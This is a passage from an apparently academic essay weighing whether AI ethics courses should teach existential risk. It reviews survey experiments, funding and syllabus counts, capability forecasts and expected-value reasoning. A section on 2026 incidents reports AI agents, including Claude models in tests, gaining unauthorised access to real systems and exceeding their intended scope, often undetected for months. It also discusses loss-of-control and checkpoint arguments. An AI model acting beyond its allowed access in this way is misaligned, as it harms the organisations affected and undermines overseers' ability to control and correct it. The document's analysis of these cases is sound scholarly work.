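The objections have a more basic limit for anyone planning a course, because none of the four effects in the first premise concerns teaching. Even if existential risk had no influence on investors, executives or legislators, teaching it could still take an hour that would otherwise go to a lecture on discrimination.

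### What headlines do to people's worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered all three by recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

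In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

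Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

The headlines about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

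| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
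| Impact if they occurred | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of them is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall in perceived impact in the second study, which amounts to about 5% of the scale's range and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study had more participants and did not reproduce this fall.

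Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading of the table and more cautious than their paper's title. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

In the third study, participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. So the people warned about extinction already took bias, misinformation and job losses seriously. The warning might affect some students differently, because they start an ethics course having never heard of algorithmic bias.

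The experiments have two other limits. Participants read five headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. The ratings also didn't make participants choose between dangers, since they could rate all of them highly. Calo's argument is about how people choose when they have limited money or time. The studies included some measures closer to this, such as signing a petition, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings.

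### When attention can grow

The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why the effect could go either way. If the attention available for AI's effects on society is fixed, whatever future risks gain, present harms lose. But warnings about extinction might also make people more interested in AI's effects generally, and present harms could then gain too. His reasoning comes down to a subtraction:

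change in attention to present harms = change in attention to all AI harms − change in attention to future risks

Present harms lose attention only if the total grows by less than the attention to future risks does.

Häggström cites two early studies that suggest total attention to AI's risks and harms can grow. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more willing to support action on problems in AI ethics. In a 2023 analysis of several indicators, Erich Grunewald found that attention to AI ethics increased substantially over the rest of the year after that spring's extinction warnings. Swoboda and colleagues rely on the same analysis.

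The increase is hard to interpret, as Häggström acknowledges. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same spring, which would have drawn attention to every aspect of AI even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Attention to present harms might have grown faster without the warnings. Häggström also says that his sympathies are mostly with AI safety. He claims only that critics are too certain that media attention to AI safety hurts AI ethics, not that the question is settled.

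### Research, money and policy

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which attention to future risks makes individuals stop caring about present harms. They leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, notes in discussing the experiments that people can go on worrying about welfare algorithms while governments and funders lose interest in them.

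In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) provide some evidence about institutions, although the future topic they study is robot rights, not extinction. They compared publications on whether machines could deserve moral consideration or legal rights with publications on reducing algorithmic bias, and counted the grants and policy documents linked to each group.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Algorithmic bias |
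|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per publication | 0.143 | 0.434 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Scholars publish about as much on hypothetical machines as on harm to real people, which Karthikeyan and Boudourides call a blind spot. But relative to the number of publications, bias research has about three times as many grants and seven times as many policy documents as research on hypothetical machines. By these measures, funders and policymakers are paying more attention to present harms.

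Karthikeyan and Boudourides also say, citing earlier work, that research on harms to people remains comparatively underfunded. Their own count of grants suggests the opposite, although they would need the value of the grants to be sure. They state that their results do not show speculative work displacing research on present harms.

The result may not apply to extinction risk. Someone can fear that machines will escape human control without caring whether they have rights, and the two subjects may attract different funders. The Open Philanthropy grants that Loi and colleagues report suggest that existential risk, at least, does not lack funding.

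The study gives lecturers a reason not to decide how much time a topic deserves by the size of its literature. A reading list divided between robot rights and bias in proportion to publications would give robot rights 53% of the space, compared with 13% if it were divided in proportion to policy documents. Policy is probably the better guide for a professional ethics course, because graduates will have to comply with it.

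### What ethics courses contain

In 2023 the *Washington Post* published "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse", an article that *Big bang, low bar* describes as dismissive of existential risk. The headline may be right about some people at a few universities. Published counts of syllabi show no sign of this fixation in ethics courses generally, but each count has gaps.

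The widest count of syllabi is now mainly of historical interest because its data are from January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. In *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022) analysed 166 syllabi. They took 123 from a public list started by the researcher Casey Fiesler, then searched for more in regions the list covered poorly. Even so, 116 of the courses were in North America.

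Javed and colleagues used a program to group words that tend to occur together, then named the groups. Five groups concerned course content: media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications. Long-term risk did not form its own group.

Some courses may still have covered long-term risk. The most typical words in the philosophy group included "future", "robot" and "machine". Javed and colleagues suggest that these might reflect discussion of machines superior to humans, of programming ethics into machines, or of using robots in war and elder care. Because the method sorts whole syllabi into five groups, it cannot detect a single week on extinction. But the philosophy group made up only 19% of the content of courses in computer science departments, and much of its vocabulary was ordinary moral philosophy, so long-term risk is unlikely to have dominated those courses.

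Fiesler and colleagues had already sorted 115 syllabi by hand in a 2020 study. Javed and colleagues report that the courses were mostly American and that the study found fifteen topics, including philosophy, professional ethics, and civic responsibility and misinformation. The samples in the Fiesler and Javed studies partly overlap because both used Fiesler's list of courses. Lecturers chose whether to add their courses to the list, so neither sample is random.

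A more recent study found that even courses devoted to present harms can treat them unevenly. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, examined 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions. The most common themes were ethics, fairness and social impact, while justice was among the least common. The researchers define justice as giving people what they need to overcome the particular barriers they face, which goes further than making an algorithm's error rates equal.

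Andrews and colleagues had a language model score the syllabi and look for themes. The model was unreliable at simple counts, and at one point reported more syllabi than it had been given, so the researchers checked its counts by hand. They also found many of the courses by searching for phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus", so their sample cannot show how often AI ethics courses in general cover existential risk.

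But the study does suggest that courses can give justice little time for reasons unrelated to existential risk. Andrews and colleagues do not report existential risk among the themes of these courses, so removing it would not have freed any time for justice. The lecturers seem to have given their time to other parts of the same subject, such as definitions of fairness, transparency and privacy.

Professional guidelines also concentrate on present harms. Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024) wrote *Computer Science Curricula 2023* on behalf of three professional societies to set out what computer science students should learn. They deliberately minimized the core, which every graduate must know. Their section on society, ethics and the profession has eleven units, including privacy, intellectual property, sustainability and the history of computing.

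The core ethics topics in ACM's *SEP CS Core* include the social implications of computing at a time when AI's capabilities are "rapidly evolving", and the use of AI in civic life, such as facial recognition and policing software. A lecturer could discuss future risks under the first topic, but its wording does not require this.

The AI chapter of the guidelines is more specific. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Eaton, Dodds and colleagues (2024) allow twelve core hours for AI, including three for applications and societal impact. They list ethics, fairness, trust, privacy, human oversight, regulation and sustainability, but do not mention existential risk, long-term risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. An optional unit on robotics covers autonomous weapons and human control. They also tell lecturers to follow advances in AI and consider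 whether to teach them, so lecturers may cover future risks but are not required to.

Departments can ignore guidelines. But if a department followed this chapter and still taught too little about bias, existential risk would not be the reason.

No one seems to have published a count, since ChatGPT appeared, of how many ethics courses teach existential risk or how long they spend on it. Some courses do teach it, including one at the University of Texas that spends a week on alignment and existential threats.

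### Why a timetable is different

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a lecturer with a fixed number of weeks has to drop a week on something else to add one on extinction. In Häggström's terms, the total cannot grow. Students might become more interested in AI ethics and read more in their own time, but nobody can plan a required course around that.

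What remains open is whether the new week replaces teaching about present harms, and whether that teaching would have been worth more.

A week on future risks takes up about 7% of a 14-week course, but how much students lose depends on what it replaces. If it replaces the only session on bias, they lose everything the course would have taught them about bias. If it replaces one of three sessions on bias, the topic falls from 21% of the course to 14%.

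The effect of replacing a session on bias with one on future risks depends on how many sessions on bias the course already has. Suppose, using made-up values, that a first session on bias is worth 10 points to students, a second 6 and a third 3, because later sessions repeat some earlier material. If a session on future risks is worth 5, replacing the only session on bias leaves students worse off by 5 points, while replacing the third of three leaves them better off by 2.

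People would argue about the figure of 5, but any value between 3 and 10 leads to the same decisions. The week on future risks should replace the third session in one course but not the only session in the other. Someone would decide differently only if they put the topic's value below 3, perhaps because the forecasts seem baseless, or above 10, perhaps because extinction seems close.

The example assumes that the third session is the least valuable, which can be wrong. A lecturer might use the first session to show that hiring software can discriminate and the second to explain how to measure fairness. The third might then cover a mathematical result that Karthikeyan and Boudourides mention: no system can satisfy all the commonly desired measures of fairness at once. Students would have to decide which measure matters most and who should choose it. That may be the best ethics lesson of the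 three, and it is close to the questions about justice that Andrews and colleagues found to be rare. A planner should therefore compare what the sessions contain instead of counting them.

The new week could also replace something other than present harms. The ethics section of the guidelines alone has eleven units, so a lecturer might cut back on computing history, intellectual property, or robot rights, a topic no less speculative than extinction. The distraction argument would then not apply, although the value of the lost session would still count against the change.

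If a department taught a shorter course, with only the three core hours on applications and societal impact, one hour on existential risk would take a third of the time. The other two hours would have to cover the seven items that Eaton and colleagues list, at least one worked application and an introduction to generative AI. That would be hard to justify unless the hour on existential risk also taught some of the required material.

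Some of the material does overlap. The same three hours include how to handle badly specified problems. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which Karthikeyan and Boudourides describe, is an example. The company trained it on past hiring decisions in a male-dominated industry, and it learned to mark down applicants from women's colleges. Amazon wanted good employees, but the tool learned to favour people like those the company had already hired. A lecturer can use this case to teach discrimination and then point out that the loss-of-control argument starts from the same difficulty of specifying a goal. This would take perhaps ten minutes and displace almost nothing. The later steps of the argument, about resisting shutdown and runaway self-improvement, have no such link to hiring software and would need time of their own.

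Electives also reduce the problem, because a student who chooses a seminar on existential risk gives up another elective and still attends the required session on bias. The seminar does need an instructor, who could have taught something else, but planners can compare that expense with other proposals when they set the department's budget.

Departments could easily measure displacement in their own courses by comparing syllabi from before and after a lecturer adds a week on future risks, to see which session it replaced. A few dozen such pairs, from universities chosen at random, would be better evidence about teaching than the newspaper headlines or the survey experiments.

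## Whether forecasts about advanced AI are well enough founded to teach

A week on future risks is a good use of course time only if the forecasts behind it are reasonably well founded. These forecasts cover AI capabilities, the social changes that will result, and catastrophe. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI capabilities, and several well-known forecasts of social effects were too dramatic. Nobody can yet check the forecasts of catastrophe, so they need a different kind of assessment.

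### Forecasts of capability

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

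| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely result does not discredit a forecaster, since events rated at 20% should happen a fifth of the time, but four together are stronger evidence of poor forecasting. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) gives about 3 in 100,000. That figure is too low because it treats the results as independent, when a general improvement in language models would raise every score at once. The superforecasters probably made one large mistake about the speed of progress, not four separate ones. Still,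 their probability for all four can't have been higher than the 2.3% they gave the Olympiad result.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median prediction for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real figure, and the experts' was 60 times. So a teacher can't correct for bias by assuming forecasters always exaggerate new technology.

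Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. This counts against Nordmann's distrust of extrapolation, though the institute points out that many of the questions were about things that change slowly. A trend is a reasonable starting point for a short-term forecast, but 38 questions over about three years provide little evidence of where it will lead in thirty years.

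The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, so if the trend holds, it will be around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

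Even people who follow this trend closely find it hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and thought it 60% likely to fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. She raised her guess to over 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure is much closer to her January prediction. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because METR had changed the tasks, but it suggests her first forecast may have been better than she thought.

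There are also doubts about the measure itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look like the same tenfold gain on METR's chart.

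The speed of AI progress is better established than the level AI has reached. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the results depend on estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then really be 12 hours, or 62.

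The most serious objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. By Naam's numbers, the internal time horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

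Naam acknowledges some replies, including that the internal data may contain tasks nobody could do and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but a gap that large is hard to explain away completely. METR's own results also show that models are weaker on tasks without checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

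Forecasts of AI capability are well enough founded to teach, even in a required course, if the teacher says exactly what they measure. For example, the teacher could say that AI completes about half of a set of software tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, rather than that "AI can do 27 hours of work," which is misleading. Engineering students can examine the more precise claim and ask whether the tasks resemble the work they expect to do.

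### Grading two examples from 2007

In 2007, Nordmann gave examples to show how credulous people were about the future, and two of them are now old enough to assess. In one, Bostrom had asked people to consider the possibility that intelligent machines would be built within 50 years. Nordmann said this "remains incredible".

Twenty of the fifty years have passed, and AI systems now do mathematics at the level of an Olympiad gold medallist and complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days. They are weaker at tasks where success is hard to define, so whether they count as human-level depends on which abilities the term covers. But a forecast that intelligent machines will exist by 2056 is no longer incredible in any ordinary sense.

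Nordmann could reply that he was judging the evidence available in 2007, and Bostrom had offered little of it. That is a fair defence of his scepticism but a poorer one of his advice to give such futures no ethical attention, because someone who graduated at 22 that year is now 41 and may well be deciding what an AI agent is allowed to do.

Nordmann did better with brain implants. Patients had gone from 2 to 40 bits a minute, and the 2006 workshop had suggested that "a similar rate of progress" might bring them to the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann took 40 bits to be five letters, or 8 bits a letter. On that basis, speech at 150 words a minute and five letters a word is about 6,000 bits a minute.

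The trouble is that "a similar rate" can mean two very different things. The speed had grown twentyfold in four years. If it kept multiplying like that, the time *t* needed to reach speech from 2006 would be given by

40 × 20^(*t*/4) = 6,000

which makes *t* about 6.7 years, so patients would have reached the speed of speech around 2013. If the speed instead kept rising by the same amount each year, which was 9.5 bits, the equation would be

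40 + 9.5*t* = 6,000

and *t* would be about 627 years. The workshop's date of 2020 fits neither. It requires the speed to double every 23 months, which is close to the usual statement of Moore's law and only half as fast as the implants had been improving. The workshop may have arrived at 2020 in some other way, but the match supports Nordmann's suspicion that Moore's law lay behind such projections.

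Researchers did make a lot of progress. In 2021, Francis Willett's team at Stanford reported that a paralysed man could write 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting, or 720 bits on the same scale. In 2023, Willett's team reached 62 words a minute by decoding attempted speech, and a team in San Francisco led by Sean Metzger reached 78. The San Francisco system's speed is about 3,100 bits a minute, or half the speed of speech, but it got roughly one word in four wrong. A team at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5% accuracy in 2024, but at about 32 words a minute.

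The forecast predicted too early a date, although it got the direction right. Between 2006 and 2023 the best speed doubled about every 2.7 years, compared with every 11 months in the period the workshop had looked at. Two measurements four years apart were a very weak basis for a growth rate. METR's trend is better founded because it includes many models over several years, but it may not last either.

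Nordmann's separate objection about transmitting thoughts still stands, since the 2023 systems decode signals that would normally move the lips, tongue and jaw. But patients could communicate much faster without transmitting thoughts, so an objection to one version of a forecast may not apply to another.

This makes a good exercise for engineering students. A teacher could give them the two measurements, ask when implants will reach the speed of speech, and let them discover that the answer could be 2013 or the twenty-seventh century.

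### Forecasts of social effects

Several prominent forecasts about digital technology and society have proved inaccurate. In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that people who could choose all their own news would end up in echo chambers, and in 2011 the activist Eli Pariser warned of "filter bubbles", in which algorithms choose the news for them. The media researcher Axel Bruns reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found that people's reading habits were far more mixed than either idea implied.

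Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of business and technology, argued that companies could use personal data to control how people behave. Research on microtargeting, which uses such data to aim advertisements at individuals, has found modest effects at most. When language models later became good at writing, some commentators expected synthetic text, images and video to destroy democratic institutions. Felix Simon and colleagues examined the many elections of 2024 and concluded that people had overestimated AI's effect on those elections.

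In all of these cases the claims about capability were largely correct. Platforms can select what people see, advertisers can aim at narrow groups, and anyone can now produce convincing fakes. The forecasters went wrong in predicting how people would respond. Readers had other sources of news, for example, and many voters already distrusted what they saw online.

Critics remember these examples because they failed, so they don't give a failure rate. A fair record would need predictions written down beforehand, each with a date and a way to check it. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament has a few of these, such as questions about the size of the labour force, but they don't resolve until 2030. The prediction that "AI will destroy democracy" has no date, so its supporters can always say that the damage is still to come.

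Social forecasts are therefore poor material for a lecture that tells students what to expect, but they work much better as exercises. Students can write out the steps between a capability and its supposed effect and look for the step that depends on how people behave. A class could try this with, for example, the current claim that AI agents will soon put most junior programmers out of work. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with office work would be useful evidence.

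### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Some forecasts about AI agents no longer depend on extrapolation. In 2024, a lecturer who warned that an agent might enter an outside organisation's computer systems without permission would have been describing a projected harm, but such events are now on record.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The company had begun reporting under a new disclosure framework only in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The growing count therefore partly reflects better reporting and is not enough on its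 own to measure how fast the problem is growing.

Other cases happened during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, another Claude model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

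The behaviour can seem common or rare depending on which of these figures is used. Nine runs in 43 is 21%. Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, which is one in 47,000. The British institute had allowed internet access and was running a demanding hacking exercise without the usual safeguards, so its 21% does not apply to everyday use. The lower figure isn't a rate for everyday use either, and Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. Students who expect to deploy agents should learn to ask how many runs or transcripts a rate is based on.

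Unauthorised access by a deployed agent is now a documented harm, though often a small one. The test results demonstrate only a tendency, because those models were not in ordinary use. A system that escapes all correction and keeps gathering resources is still a projected harm. The incidents make it much more credible that an agent pursuing a task may go past limits that people meant it to respect, which is an early step in the loss-of-control argument. The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether people could stop such an agent, though in some cases the companies learned what had happened only months later.

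METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much experts can conclude from this kind of evidence. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

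The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, though it removed nothing. If they are right, the reason for reassurance weakens as AI capabilities grow, and capabilities are growing fast. That is a good reason to teach the question to future engineers now. But the reviewers only describe what would happen if safeguards failed to keep up, and they don't predict that this will happen.

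### How likely is a catastrophe?

Forecasts of catastrophe are usually probabilities estimated by experts. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals gave a median probability of 5% that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey predates today's AI agents, and only about 15% of the people contacted took part.

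The survey's answers also depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. A teacher who quotes either date without the question leaves out information students need to judge the forecast.

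In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. Debate between the groups hardly narrowed the gap. The experts were less wrong about AI benchmarks, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-term risk. Their accuracy so far therefore doesn't show which group to believe about that risk.

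Vivid stories may also influence these estimates. Agar and Vilaça argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that fictional machines such as Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, make it harder for people to judge future risks rationally. This could affect students more than specialists. Such stories could also lower the estimates, since some people dismiss a risk because it reminds them of a film.

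Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They said that a government that restricts what people may do has to justify its reasons to those who disagree, and that a probability can be justified in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate the probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory of AI exists. The third is personal judgment, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has shown skill at this kind of question.

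It is nearly impossible to show that someone is good at forecasting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of twenty unprecedented disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.01% chance, and none of the disasters happens. If the disasters are independent, the first forecaster thought this outcome 82% likely (0.99²⁰) and the second thought it 99.8% likely. Although their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the outcome favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only about 1.2, so anyone who trusted them equally beforehand would still have little reason to prefer one.

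The usual reply is correct that governments have to act anyway, and that a government which ignores a risk is treating its probability as close to zero without defending that number either. But this doesn't make the estimates any better. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, such as better defences against cyberattack. That seems right where such policies exist. The difficult cases are measures like a halt to AI development, which would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit if the risk is tiny but might be justified if the risk is large.

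Another reply is to improve the estimates. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the problem goes beyond missing probabilities, because analysts have not yet imagined some of the events they would need to assess. Their solution draws partly on terrorism insurance. The American government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta, in a scenario that specified the street corner and wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write similarly detailed stories about AI disasters, and an independent team of underwriters to estimate how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process.

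The method would make people's assumptions easier to criticise. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that it can reduce exaggerated fears, since a story may turn out to be implausible once its writer has to explain every step. But the underwriters would have no more past cases to learn from than anyone else. They can estimate the damage from a bomb because physicists know how radioactive dust spreads, whereas no one knows as much about how a superintelligent system would behave.

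It may be more useful to ask what would have to happen before a catastrophe became possible. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for chips, power and repairs, so a system that eliminated humanity would destroy its own support. That would change only if machines took over mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, or if governments gave AI control of weapons of mass destruction. They call these steps checkpoints, at which people would see the danger growing and could intervene. One author is a vice president at Google, but readers can assess the argument without relying on his word.

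Checkpoints help only if people notice when AI has passed one, and recent experience is not very reassuring. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public can't easily check such judgments. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

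Forecasts of catastrophe are too weak for a teacher to present any single probability, such as 5% or 0.38%, as established fact. The arguments about how to handle such probabilities are much better founded, and students can study them without first choosing one.

### Multiplying a guess by eight billion

Many people who take extinction seriously think the exact probability hardly matters because the loss would be so large. Roache's view that ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable can lead in this direction. The calculation is simple:

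expected deaths = probability of extinction × number of people alive

With eight billion people, a 0.01% probability of extinction gives 800,000 expected deaths and a 10% probability gives 800 million. Both numbers are enormous, but a government can only pay for a programme that might lower the probability, so the case for acting also depends on how much the programme costs and how much risk it removes. The table below shows the cost per expected life saved for an imagined $10 billion programme if it removes a hundredth of the risk or only a millionth.

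| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Cost per life if the programme removes a hundredth of the risk | Cost per life if it removes a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | $1.25 million | $12.5 billion |
| 1% | 80 million | $12,500 | $125 million |
| 10% | 800 million | $1,250 | $12.5 million |

American transport officials consider a safety measure worthwhile up to about $13 million per life saved. By that standard, a programme that removes a hundredth of the risk is well worth its cost at every probability in the table, while one that removes a millionth is barely worthwhile even if the probability of extinction is 10%. The programme's effectiveness therefore matters more than the much-debated probability of extinction, and there is even less evidence about it. A lecturer who shows students only the column of expected deaths leaves out effectiveness, the most uncertain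 number in the calculation.

Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it would outweigh everything else. That objection applies to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but not to the table, where the loss is eight billion lives and a small enough probability or effect makes the programme a waste of money.

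The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a better check for what he calls mere possibility arguments, which are arguments that people should act on something because it could happen. His test is to look for an opposite possibility and ask whether it has equal support. If it does, neither possibility is a reason to act.

The opposite of "building advanced AI could cause extinction" is "failing to build it could cause extinction", perhaps because only advanced AI could have stopped an engineered plague. If building AI adds a probability *p* of extinction and removes a probability *q*, the expected deaths from building it are

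(*p* − *q*) × 8 billion

This is zero when *p* and *q* are equal, and negative when *q* is larger. Someone who multiplies *p* by eight billion without mentioning *q* assumes that the opposite possibility has no support.

Whether the two possibilities have equal support depends on how specific the claim is. The support is clearly unequal for present AI agents. Companies have recorded agents exceeding their limits and entering other people's systems, but there is no comparable record of agents preventing disasters by doing so. The worry about agents is therefore more than a mere possibility, and it passes Hansson's test.

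Extinction is a closer case. The incidents support an early step in the argument that AI could escape control, and nothing quite like them supports the claim that humanity will die out without advanced AI. But pandemics have killed millions of people, though none has come close to killing everyone, and AI might plausibly help develop vaccines. The risk from building AI seems somewhat better supported, but not well enough to estimate how much larger *p* is than *q*, which the calculation requires.

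The test also applies to the argument that a single lecture on extinction could inspire the student who later prevents it. The lecture could equally inspire a student to join a company that is racing to build superintelligence. Without evidence about what such lectures lead students to do, the two possibilities cancel out, and the lecture has to be justified by what the whole class learns.

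## Technology assessment and scenario methods, step by step

Several well-known forecasts about digital technology failed because the forecasters guessed wrongly how people would respond to it. Since the 1960s, researchers have been developing methods for this problem that break a claim about the future into steps, so that others can see where the guesses are. These methods can help people notice consequences they would otherwise have missed, though they don't make the future knowable.

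An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A hospital uses an AI agent to manage one clinic's appointment list. At first the agent books patients in the order their doctors refer them, sends reminders and fills cancelled slots. It does this well, so after a year the managers let it reorder the list to waste fewer appointments.

### From advising legislators to advising designers

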